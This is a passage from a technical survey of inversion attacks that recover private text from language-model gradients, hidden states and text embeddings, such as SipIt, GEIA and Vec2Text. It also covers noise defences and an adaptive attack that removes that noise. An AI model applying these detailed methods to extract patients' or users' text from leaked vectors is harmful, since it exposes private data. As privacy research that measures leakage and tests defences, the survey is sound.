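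The objection is strongest for LoRA. One reason is that LAMP failed on LoRA updates too, but the more general reason is that these updates have low rank. The GHOST experiments used LLaMA and Gemma models trained with LoRA at rank 8, a common default. At that rank, the gradient of one matrix can't span even the ten tokens in the sentence about Maria Keller.

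## One vector per token: recovering prompts from hidden states

The attacks described so far all started from a parameter gradient, so it is hard to tell whether they worked because the leak was a gradient or because it kept many tokens separate. Hidden states help distinguish these explanations because they come from an ordinary forward pass, as a text embedding does, but give the attacker one vector per token instead of one for the whole text. For a short sentence, they contain far fewer numbers than the gradient of even one query matrix, but an attacker who also has the weights can still recover the text exactly.

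In split inference, the client on a user's computer looks up the token embeddings, may run a few layers, and sends the resulting hidden states to a server that runs the rest of the model. If the client runs no layers, the server's operator only has to find each vector's nearest entry in the public embedding table to recover the tokens. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) showed that this matching remains effective even after the client has fine-tuned the model. As a defence, the paper has the client rotate all the vectors with a secret matrix, and the server computes in the rotated coordinates. This cut the share of tokens found among the ten best guesses from over 35% to at most 1.3%. But rotation preserves lengths and distances, so the operator can still see where a token repeats.

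Deeper in the model, looking up a vector in the embedding table no longer works, because each vector also depends on the preceding words. It isn't obvious that such a vector still identifies the text.

### Why different prompts get different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost always does in a decoder, a model that processes text from left to right. Write r(s; θ) for the hidden state of the last token of prompt s at the last layer, where θ stands for all the weights. Then, with probability one,

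s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective, or one-to-one.

The result is surprising because parts of the model clearly discard information. Normalisation, for instance, removes most of the information about a vector's length. But the theorem concerns only vectors that come from actual token sequences, and there are finitely many of those. The proof fixes two prompts and asks for which weights they collide, meaning that they get the same vector. The squared distance between their vectors is a function of the weights:

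h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

All the operations in the model, including softmax and smooth activation functions, are real-analytic, which means that near every point a convergent power series describes them exactly. Combining such functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, θ² − 2 is zero at two points on the number line, and a number drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of equaling either.

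To show that h isn't zero everywhere, it's enough to find one set of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states. If the prompts differ in the last token, the weights can zero out everything except that token's own vector. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the collision sets of all pairs together still have no volume, and randomly chosen initial weights fall outside them.

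After any fixed number of training steps, the weights still avoid the collisions with probability one. A step of gradient descent, θ − η∇ℓ(θ), only stretches and bends the space of weights, except on another set of measure zero, so it can't flatten a region with volume onto a set with zero volume.

Real training departs from these assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that the argument treats weights as exact real numbers and doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

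The proof also relies on position vectors like those in GPT-2 to separate prompts that end in the same token but have different lengths. Models with rotary encoding don't have these vectors. If a prompt is a single token repeated, attention in such a model averages identical vectors, so the last hidden state is the same however often the token occurs, whatever the model's weights. Llama and Gemma models avoid this exact collision in normal use because their tokenisers put a start marker before the text.

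### Five billion pairs without a collision

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. No two vectors were closer than 0.000001, the threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

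Two randomly chosen prompts are seldom similar, so the researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma-3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These pairs differ only in the last token, and that difference is probably easy to preserve because the last token's own vector feeds directly into the final state. Changing a single digit near the start of a long document would be a harder test.

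### SipIt tries one token at a time

The same paper presents an attack called SipIt, which requires the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at some layer, not just the theorem's single vector.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Maria", "Keller" and "Monday", and the secret prompt is "Maria Keller". The attacker has the prompt's two hidden states, h₁ and h₂. The decoder's attention is causal, so h₁ depends only on the first token. The attacker runs each of the three tokens through the model and finds that only "Maria" reproduces h₁. They then run "Maria Maria", "Maria Keller" and "Maria Monday", and find that only "Maria Keller" has a second hidden state that matches h₂.

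This takes at most six checks, three for each position. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V checks, where V is the vocabulary size. For ten tokens on GPT-2, that is about 500,000 checks, compared with 10⁴⁷ possible texts. Unlike DAGER, SipIt has a separate target for each token, so the number of tokens can exceed the model's width.

SipIt uses input gradients to decide which tokens to try first, so it usually doesn't have to try the whole vocabulary. On GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order was just as accurate but took 65 minutes. An older gradient-based search for prompts, which lacks the token-by-token check, recovered nothing in 102 minutes. One in ten test prompts was made of random tokens, so SipIt can't have relied on knowledge of English.

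The attack also tolerates small errors in the leaked vectors. It is certain to succeed if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits, SipIt still recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts.

### How the search can miss a token

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a later study of GPT-2, shows how important it is to check candidates often. Its attack also works one position at a time, with the last layer's states as the target. It starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and uses input gradients to adjust it until the model's output is close to the leaked state. It tests real tokens only after this adjustment, starting with those nearest the adjusted vector. SipIt, by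 contrast, tests a real token at every step and stops as soon as one matches.

With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per token, the attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. The two studies' methods also met on the same 100 prompts:

| Attack | Exact match (%) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, 2,000 candidates | 73 | 17.8 |
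| 2,000 steps, 10,000 candidates | 96 | 30.6 |
| SipIt | 100 | 0.65 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement from 66.9% to 97.5% to the wider choice of candidates. The longer search probably contributed about as much, since a separate test with 2,000 steps and only 2,000 candidates already gave about 84%. The hidden states were equally informative in every run, so the failures came from the search, as they did when TAG and LAMP failed on GPT-2's gradients.

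Most of the wrong tokens were common ones, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings have many close neighbours, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Common words also appear more often, which gives the attacker more chances to get them wrong, but names, technical terms and digits do seem easier to recover. In the example sentence, the attacker is more likely to recover "chemotherapy" than "the".

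A wrong token affects the recovery of every later token, because the attacker computes their states from the wrong prefix. In the run with 66.9% exact matches, about 150 prompts failed, with between three and four wrong tokens each on average. The attacker can detect these failures because the recovered text reproduces the leaked states almost perfectly only up to the first error. By the end of the prompt, the mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger in failed recoveries than in successful ones.

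### What the last vector gives on its own

Słowikowski and Majewski write that their method applies directly to services that return embeddings from GPT-type models. That is true only if the service returns a vector for every token, but embedding services normally return one per text. If the attacker has only the last hidden state of the ten-word sentence, they can't test "Maria" on its own, because they have nothing to compare it with. They can only test complete texts, and there are 10⁴⁷ of those.

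By the theorem, only one of these texts gives exactly the right vector, and an attacker who guessed it could confirm it with a single forward pass. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues call an efficient algorithm for doing so from the final vector alone "nontrivial" and leave it to future work.

A good cryptographic hash identifies a document for all practical purposes but gives no hint of its contents, since changing one letter changes the whole hash. Hidden states are more helpful to an attacker because similar texts often have similar vectors, so a partly correct guess can produce a vector close to the leaked one.

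In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much text an attacker can recover from the last token's vector. They trained a small network on 640,000 pairs of texts and vectors to convert a vector into several artificial token embeddings, from which a second language model writes out the text. The attacker needs such pairs for training, but not the target model's weights.

On 16-token Wikipedia passages, Rep2Text achieved ROUGE-1 scores of 46 to 64 across four target models, using the best layer of each. It scored 55 on Mistral-7B and 48 on Llama-3.1-8B, while SipIt recovered prompts from both models perfectly when given the hidden states of all positions. The methods may explain part of the difference, since SipIt uses the model's weights and checks its guesses, while Rep2Text generates a single answer.

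Longer texts were harder to recover. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 60 for 8 tokens to about 36 for 64, though the topic usually remained recognisable. When Zhao and colleagues trained the network on mismatched pairs of texts and vectors, its output was far worse, so the second model wasn't simply inventing plausible text. They also retrained Vec2Text for these vectors. It did about as well on Wikipedia passages, but its rounds of correction barely improved the results.

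These scores measure how much one trained attack could extract, and a better attack might extract more. If the decoder meets the theorem's conditions, the vector determines all the words in the prompt, including those the attack missed.

### Does pooling destroy the text?

Many search encoders average their hidden states, a form of pooling, instead of using the last one. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025) state in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* that pooling makes the mapping from text to embedding "not one-to-one".

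Averaging can merge different inputs. For example, the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average as two copies of (1, 1). But two texts collide only if their hidden states average to exactly the same 768 numbers, and a lossy step doesn't guarantee that such texts exist. A decoder also contains lossy steps, and the theorem still holds for it.

The theorem covers only decoders, however, so it doesn't prove that pooled encoders give different texts the same vector. Słowikowski and Majewski call encoders an open question. Part of the proof carries over, because an average of real-analytic functions is also real-analytic. The proof would still need to show that for every pair of texts, some weights give them different vectors. With rotary encoding and no start or end markers, no weights can do this for two texts that repeat the same token a different number of times, because all their token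 vectors are identical and pooling them doesn't recover the count. For ordinary texts, exact collisions seem very unlikely, so Morris and colleagues ignore them.

Tests can make it more plausible that the mapping from inputs to embeddings is one-to-one, but they can't prove it. The 2026 study *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* describes a search for collisions among averaged embeddings of DNA sequences and warns that such a search proves neither that the mapping is one-to-one nor that anyone can invert it in practice.

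### When distinct vectors are too close

For an attacker, near-collisions matter more than exact ones. If the other hidden states stay the same, changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" moves the average by a tenth of the difference between the two words' states in a ten-token sentence, and by only one five-hundredth in a 500-token passage. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves the related result that averaging each vector in a collection with more of the others draws them all towards a common mean.

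Training search encoders partly counteracts this by pushing apart texts with different meanings. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) measures how much averaging hides differences between the token vectors of two texts. On about 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score was 0.396 for BERT, compared with 0.029 and 0.018 for two search encoders built from it. However, these were random pairs, not texts that differ in a single word.

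Researchers have also built near-collisions on purpose. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that repeating the last token of a sequence once more changes the final vector less and less as the sequence grows, if position information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference came close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Near-collisions don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that the vectors differ but sets no minimum difference.

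*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, 2020) describes looser near-collisions. It used input gradients to write texts that models wrongly scored as similar to an unrelated one. In a document search, such texts moved irrelevant documents from a median rank of 1,000 to around 10. This shows that a high similarity score can be misleading. It doesn't show that an embedding fits several texts equally well, because the texts didn't have the same vector as the target.

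Rounding can make two nearly identical vectors collide. Von Strauss proved that errors smaller than half the smallest distance between any two vectors in a set can't make any of them coincide, while larger errors may. On Llama-3.1-8B, rounding the last-token vectors to 8 bits per number produced no collisions among the sampled prompts, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs. The 4-bit version was especially coarse because its 16 levels covered the full range of values in each layer, so a few very large entries left little resolution for the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but that changes the model rather than the precision of its output.

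Kuratov and colleagues' limit on how much text one vector can hold also means that, once texts are long enough, some different texts must share the same vector. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each, such collisions are certain beyond 786 tokens. Most possible texts of that length are gibberish, so these collisions do little to protect a real text such as a medical record.

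Small differences between meaningful texts are a more practical obstacle. *TIDE* (2026) compared a one-billion-parameter Llama model's hidden states before and after swapping one word in a sentence. The states stayed close through most layers, and when the swapped words were numbers, they stayed close even in the last layer. An attacker who can test candidates one by one may still be able to use this small gap, but a trained decoder that writes out a single answer can easily miss it. In one reconstruction by Zhao and colleagues, a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list of 14 films submitted to the 80th.

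## One vector per text: Vec2Text

A single text embedding gives an attacker only one condition, φ(x) = e, where φ is the encoder, x is the whole text and e is the leaked vector. The attacker therefore cannot confirm the text token by token, as the exact attacks on gradients and hidden states do.

An attacker can't test the opening of a text on its own. The embeddings of "Maria Keller" and "Maria court" both differ from the embedding of the ten-word sentence, and much of each difference comes from the eight missing words. The attacker therefore has to compare complete texts, and there are far too many to try.

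An attacker with the encoder's weights could still use input gradients to improve a guess. Morris and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send queries, like any customer of a commercial encoder. But each query returns a full vector and not just a similarity score, so the attacker can see in which direction a guess is off. The attacker can also embed millions of public texts and train a network to turn vectors back into text.

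### From sets of words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan trained two such networks in 2020, both of which return an unordered set of words. One makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word in the vocabulary. The other predicts one word at a time, given the words it has already predicted. Trained on 200,000 sentences from books, the second network had an F1 of 60 on averaged BERT vectors of other book sentences. Training it on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead lowered the score only to 55, so the attacker doesn't need texts that closely resemble the secret ones.

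F1 doesn't show which words an attack recovers. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) found that both networks mostly return stop words such as "the" and "to", and recover less than 3% of the names and other named entities. A set of words also leaves out their order, so "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" give the same set.

Their own attack, GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack), trains GPT-2 to write out the text. The leaked vector takes the place of the first token's vector, and the model learns to predict each word from this vector and the words before it. On chat messages of about 12 words, GEIA recovered 28% to 56% of the named entities, depending on the encoder. Its ROUGE-1 was between 60 and 72, while a GPT-2 given the message's first token and the preceding conversation, but no embedding, scored only 23, so the words came largely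 from the vector. On Wikipedia sentences, which contain many more different names, GEIA recovered only 15% to 18% of the named entities. Most of its attempts to recover a question about the population of Fresno produced one about the population of "the city".

When Tragoudaras and colleagues repeated these experiments, GEIA's scores hardly changed, but the older networks did better than Li and colleagues had reported. On the Wikipedia sentences, the network that predicts one word at a time had a higher F1 than GEIA for all five encoders, but it found less than 3% of the named entities. GEIA's advantage on such text is that the words it finds are more informative.

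All these attacks produce one guess and never check it by embedding it again. When Morris and colleagues tried the word-set attack and a GPT-2 decoder like GEIA's on 32-token Wikipedia passages, the token F1 scores were 51 and 47, respectively, and neither attack recovered any passage exactly.

### Guess, embed and correct

Vec2Text also starts with a guess from a trained model. Morris and colleagues took five million Wikipedia passages, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR-base, a search encoder whose vectors have 768 numbers. They then trained T5, a model that turns one sequence into another, to produce each passage from its vector. Because T5 takes a sequence as input, a small network first expands the vector into a sequence of 16 vectors. On new passages, the first guess has a token F1 of 67 but never matches the passage exactly.

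The attacker embeds this guess and passes the result to a second T5 model, the corrector, which receives

- the target embedding e,
- the embedding of the current guess, φ(x̂),
- the difference e − φ(x̂),
- the tokens of the guess.

The corrector writes a new guess, which the attacker embeds in turn, and the process repeats.

A simplified encoder shows why the difference is useful. Suppose the encoder only averaged fixed word vectors, and the guess was "Maria Keller starts treatment at the clinic on Tuesday morning". Writing each word for its vector, the difference would be

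e − φ(x̂) = (chemotherapy − treatment + Monday − Tuesday) / 10

The eight correct words cancel out, so the difference contains only the two errors. A real encoder mixes the words, so they don't cancel as neatly, but the corrector can learn from millions of examples which differences tend to go with which changes to the text. It can therefore partly replace an input gradient, without access to the encoder's weights.

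To train the corrector, the attacker runs the first model on the training passages, embeds its guesses, and uses the true passages as targets. This trains the corrector for only one round of correction. Repeated rounds still work, probably because the guesses in the training data range from poor to nearly right. The slowest model took about two days to train on four GPUs.

In the simplest version, the attacker keeps one guess per round. Sequence-level beam search keeps b guesses. In each round, it generates b corrections of each guess, embeds them all, and keeps the b different texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. With b = 8, the widest beam Morris and colleagues tried, 50 rounds take up to 3,200 queries. Those queries would have cost about one cent for a 32-token passage at the 2023 price of OpenAI's encoder.

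### Four rounds on one sentence

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with the first sentence of a Wikipedia article about the artist Nabo Gass. These are the main details in each round, where the first row is the initial guess and the last is the correct text:

| Round | Cosine with target | Date of birth | Place of birth | Described as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
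| 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

The attack gets the unusual name right from the start, and the date and town by the third round. The third guess lacks only the comma after "August", so it fails exact match, but it still reveals when and where Gass was born.

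Cosine similarity guides the search well, unlike the gradient distance that LAMP used to order words. Across 1,000 reconstructions, it correlated strongly with BLEU, and very few texts had a high cosine but a low BLEU. Morris and colleagues also found no sign that collisions were a problem in practice.

### What the queries contribute

The main tests used Wikipedia passages with GTR-base, and web passages with ada-002, an encoder that OpenAI sells access to:

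| Encoder and text length | Attack | Exact match (%) | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | First guess | 0.0 | 67 | 31.9 |
| | 1 round | 0.0 | 80 | 50.7 |
| | 20 rounds | 40.2 | 96 | 83.9 |
| | 50 rounds | 40.6 | 97 | 85.4 |
| | 50 rounds with beam search | 92.0 | 99 | 97.3 |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens | First guess | 0.0 | 61 | 26.2 |
| | 50 rounds | 14.8 | 87 | 62.3 |
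| | 50 rounds with beam search | 60.9 | 96 | 83.4 |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens | First guess | 0.6 | 54 | 17.0 |
| | 50 rounds | 3.4 | 78 | 44.4 |
| | 50 rounds with beam search | 8.0 | 84 | 55.0 |

On GTR-base, the last 30 rounds without beam search added almost nothing, but beam search more than doubled the share of exact matches. Both searches used the same leaked vectors, so those vectors contained enough information to recover at least 92% of the passages. The simpler search missed more than half of those passages, much as TAG and LAMP missed text that GPT-2's gradients contained.

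Another experiment removed the feedback from the encoder. Morris and colleagues trained a second corrector that receives the target vector and the current guess but not the guess's embedding. After 50 rounds without beam search, it had recovered 4.2% of the passages exactly, compared with 52.0% for the corrector with feedback. Both had the same evidence about the secret text, so the queries account for the difference. (The 52.0% doesn't match the 40.6% in the table, although the setting appears to be the same. Exact match can vary this much because a single comma decides it.)

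The quality of the first guess matters little. Morris and colleagues replaced the trained guess with random tokens, with the word "the" repeated 32 times, and with an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. After 20 rounds, exact match was between 49.8% and 52.0% for all three replacements and for the trained guess.

Ada-002 vectors have 1,536 entries, twice as many as GTR-base vectors, yet Vec2Text recovered fewer of the 32-token passages from them. This is further evidence that the number of entries is a poor predictor of how easily an attacker can recover text from a vector. The result doesn't prove that ada-002 is the safer encoder, because Morris and colleagues used different texts for the two encoders and had to train a separate attack for each.

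### Names in clinical notes

To test the attack on more sensitive text, Morris and colleagues used notes from MIMIC-III, an American hospital database, and cut each note to 32 tokens. Because the database contains no real names, they used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones, and kept only notes with at least one name. They used the attack trained on Wikipedia, with GTR-base as the encoder.

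Vec2Text recovered 26% of the notes exactly, but 94% of the first names, 95% of the last names and 89% of the full names. Its first guess alone found only 11% of the full names. The names were fake, so the rest of a note can't have revealed much about them, and the attack must have recovered them mainly from the vector.

Specialised terms such as "hypoxic" were harder to recover than general words such as "arrived". One failed reconstruction had "Arpson" instead of the surname "Arntson" and several wrong abbreviations, but it was still clear that the patient was an infant with a breathing tube. An inexact reconstruction of a note like the sentence about Maria Keller could therefore still reveal who the patient is and why she is at the clinic.

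Vec2Text generally did better on common words than on rare ones in other texts as well, probably because it generates its guesses with a language model, which is more likely to produce common words. The search through GPT-2's hidden states had more trouble with common words.

### How recovery depends on length

On ada-002, the exact-match rate fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% at 81. Some decline is inevitable because a longer text has more tokens to get wrong. If token errors were independent, 60.9% at 32 tokens would mean an error rate of about 1.5% per token, and about 28% of the 81-token passages would be recovered exactly. The actual 8.0% implies an error rate of about 3.1% per token, so individual tokens also became harder to recover. This is consistent with pooling, which gives each token a smaller share of the average in a longer text.

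Morris and colleagues also tested the attack on BEIR, a collection of search datasets, after training it on web passages of up to 128 tokens. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated part of this test with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released:

| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
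| Tweets (Signal-1M) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Wikipedia passages (Natural Questions) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News (TREC-News) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

These datasets differ in more than length. The longer texts also tend to have more specialised subjects, and the web passages resemble the training data. Even so, passages of a hundred tokens or more are clearly much safer from this attack than single sentences. At 128 tokens the original token F1 was still 51.5, so the attack recovered about half the words of a news article, enough to show its subject. Search systems often embed chunks of several hundred tokens, and Morris and colleagues did not test texts that long.

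Part of the effect comes from the attack's training. Seputis and colleagues found that each released model works best on texts about as long as those in its training data. The 128-token model recovered only 4.8% of web passages cut to 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues had originally recovered 60.9%, but with a 32-token model they never released. Shortness alone can't explain the low score, because the same 128-token model did very well on Quora questions, which are even shorter. But those questions are complete, whereas a passage cut to 32 tokens usually stops mid-sentence, which rarely happens in the longer training passages. An attacker who knows roughly how long the stolen texts are can avoid such problems by training on similar texts.

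### Do the results hold up?

Where Seputis and colleagues had the right model, they confirmed the main results. With 50 rounds and beam search, they recovered 94.0% of the 32-token passages from GTR-base and 8.1% of the 81-token passages from ada-002. Without beam search, their exact match on GTR-base was 59.1%, compared with 40.6% in the original, but the BLEU scores differed by less than one point. The lower scores on other datasets may be due to small samples, with as few as 90 texts in the original, and to longer-trained models that weren't released. Seputis and colleagues didn't train their own models, so they confirmed that the released ones work but not that someone else could build them.

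They also tested the attack on passwords, which have little or no grammar for a language model to exploit. It recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings, for reasons that remain unclear. The inversion model for ada-002 had never trained on passwords, so an attack built for them would presumably recover more.

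Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text from scratch for newer commercial encoders. They attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. Each of the five sets of test texts had 800 items of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of the sentence about Maria Keller, which has 64. The attack ran for at most five rounds without beam search. These are the exact-match rates in percent, ignoring capital letters:

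| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related texts are requests people typed to a chatbot, not medical records. Many follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embedding, so it isn't clear how much of the 47.4% came from it. For Maria Keller's sentence, the 14.4% on Wikipedia passages may be the better guide, since the passages and the sentence are both ordinary statements with names in them.

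These rates are best read as a minimum. On GTR-base, this version of the attack recovered 9% of short Wikipedia passages, while the 2023 version recovered 92% of passages that were probably longer. The 2023 version had been trained on Wikipedia and used a beam search and ten times as many rounds. The table also doesn't establish that text-embedding-3-small leaks the most, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and another method might rank the encoders differently.

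Training an inverter for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, and the result works only for that encoder. Some newer attacks need no trained inverter. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes one of these, Zero2Text.

### Adding noise to the vectors

The simplest defence is for the data owner to add random noise to each embedding before storing it:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

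where every entry of ε comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and λ sets the strength. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which rates the first ten search results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Noise λ | BLEU of the reconstruction | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
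| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

(The text of their paper says that search still works at a noise level of 0.1, but these figures show that it doesn't. The description fits 0.001.)

Noise at a level of 0.01 ruins the reconstruction but reduces search quality by only 2%. The noise alone lowers the cosine between a GTR-base vector and its original to about 0.92. Search still works because documents on different subjects have vectors that are far apart, but the attack has to distinguish nearly identical sentences. In the Nabo Gass example, two versions with different birthdays differed by less than a hundredth in cosine.

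Seputis and colleagues confirmed the effect of noise and suggested rounding each number in the embedding to 8 bits instead. On five datasets, rounding reduced BLEU from 36–63 to 16–27 and left search quality almost unchanged. It also avoids having to choose a noise level.

Both tests have the same weakness, because the attack was trained on clean vectors and never adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows about the rounding can round their own training vectors the same way. Morris and colleagues said that training on noisy vectors might help the attacker.

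### Removing the noise again

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, tested an attacker who adapts to the noise. They assumed that the encoder's owner adds fresh noise to every vector the service returns, including those for the attacker's own queries. The attacker either knows the noise level or can estimate it by submitting the same text repeatedly and measuring how much the returned vectors vary. Ten such queries are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 1%.

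Simply training Vec2Text on noisy vectors works poorly, because the corrector depends on the difference between two vectors that both contain noise:

e_noisy − φ_noisy(x̂) = (e − φ(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise in the target embedding and in the guess's embedding. With 768 numbers and a noise level of 0.01, each has a length of about 0.28, and their difference has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the first bracket shrinks but the second does not, so even for a perfect guess the corrector would receive a difference of about 0.39 that is pure noise. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap". An attacker could average many queries to remove ε₂, but could not remove ε₁ this way because it is part of the stolen vector, and there is only one copy of that vector.

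Their attack, DAEI, therefore first passes every vector through a denoiser, a network h that estimates the clean vector z from the noisy vector y. Normally, training such a network requires clean examples to compare its output with. Wang and colleagues instead use a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the expected squared error without them:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ²

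where d is the number of entries, σ is the noise level, and the divergence, div h(y), adds up how strongly each output entry responds to the same entry of the input. Two extreme cases show how this works. A network that returns y unchanged has a divergence of d, so the formula gives dσ², which is exactly the error from leaving the noise in. A network that always returns the same vector has a divergence of zero, and subtracting dσ² corrects for the noise in y. Training looks for a network between these extremes, which keeps what the vectors of real texts have in common and suppresses the rest.

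Wang and colleagues then train the first-guess model on the denoised vectors, adjust the denoiser and this model together, and give the corrector denoised versions of both the target and the guess. On texts of up to 32 tokens with GTR-base and a noise level of 0.01, the results were:

| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Vec2Text on noisy vectors, trained on clean ones | 13.5 | 50.1 |
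| Vec2Text on noisy vectors, trained on noisy ones | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| Separate denoiser | 36.2 | 72.1 |
| Complete DAEI | 48.8 | 77.2 |

DAEI thus recovers most of what the noise had protected. The separate denoiser reduces the squared error of the vectors by only 29%, yet this nearly doubles BLEU compared with noisy training alone. Adjusting the denoiser together with the text model makes it slightly worse at removing noise but still improves the text, presumably because the denoiser then preserves the directions that matter most for choosing words.

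The results vary with the type of text. On medical exam questions, which were not in the training data, BLEU was 48.7 with noise and 66.9 without. On news items it was only 7.9 with noise, but it was only 10.2 without. Wang and colleagues don't report exact matches, but a BLEU of 49 usually means that some words are still wrong.

In one respect, their assumptions make the attack harder than it may be in practice. If a company embeds its documents with a commercial encoder and adds the noise to the vectors itself before storing them, an attacker can get clean vectors from the same encoder for any number of public texts. The attacker could then add the noise to those vectors and train the denoiser on pairs of clean and noisy vectors, without needing Stein's formula.

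Defences therefore need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them, and the choice of attacker matters. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) tests a newer way of perturbing embeddings against a version of Vec2Text fine-tuned on the perturbed vectors. This is a fairer test than an attack trained on clean vectors, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment this kind of adaptation raised BLEU by less than six points, while DAEI raised it by 35.

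More noise would weaken DAEI too. At a noise level of 0.02, twice what it had trained for, its BLEU was 39.7. The level can't rise much further without harming search. Search had broken down completely at 0.1, though neither study measured its quality between 0.01 and 0.1. Gradients can take more noise because it averages out over many texts, whereas a search engine compares each stored vector individually, so each must stay close to its original.

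## Inverting a text embedding with more or less access to the encoder

Vec2Text assumes an attacker who can query the encoder but doesn't have its weights. An attacker who steals vectors made by a public encoder can also get its weights, while one who steals a company's database may have no access to the encoder. Researchers have tested both situations and several in between, always giving the attacker one vector per text.

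### Searching with the encoder's weights

An attacker who has the encoder's weights can use input gradients to bring the embedding of a guess closer to the leaked vector, as in the searches through hidden states. Song and Raghunathan tried this on sentences from books. Their direct search, which adjusts mixtures of word vectors, worked fairly well on two small encoders they had trained, but failed almost completely on BERT and its more compact relative ALBERT.

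They suggest that the search found synonyms or related words, because the higher layers of a deep model represent meaning more abstractly. That can't fully explain an F1 of 0.9 on BERT, because a paraphrase usually shares words such as "the" and "was" with the original and would score much higher. More likely, the search got stuck on mixtures of word vectors that had little to do with the text. The search did much better on embeddings from BERT's lower layers.

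Their second method avoids the deep layers. The attacker embeds 200,000 other sentences and fits a linear map M from each text embedding to the plain average of the sentence's word vectors. Applied to the stolen vector e, this map gives an estimate of the same average for the secret text. The attacker then looks for a small set of words that would produce it, by minimising

‖Vᵀz − M(e)‖² + λ Σ z_i, with every z_i ≥ 0

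where V is the table of word vectors and z_i is the contribution of word i. For the ten-word sentence about Maria Keller, the ideal solution has a contribution of 0.1 for each of its words and zero for all others. The penalty λ pushes most contributions to zero, and the attacker keeps the words above a threshold. Word order is lost, since an average is the same in any order.

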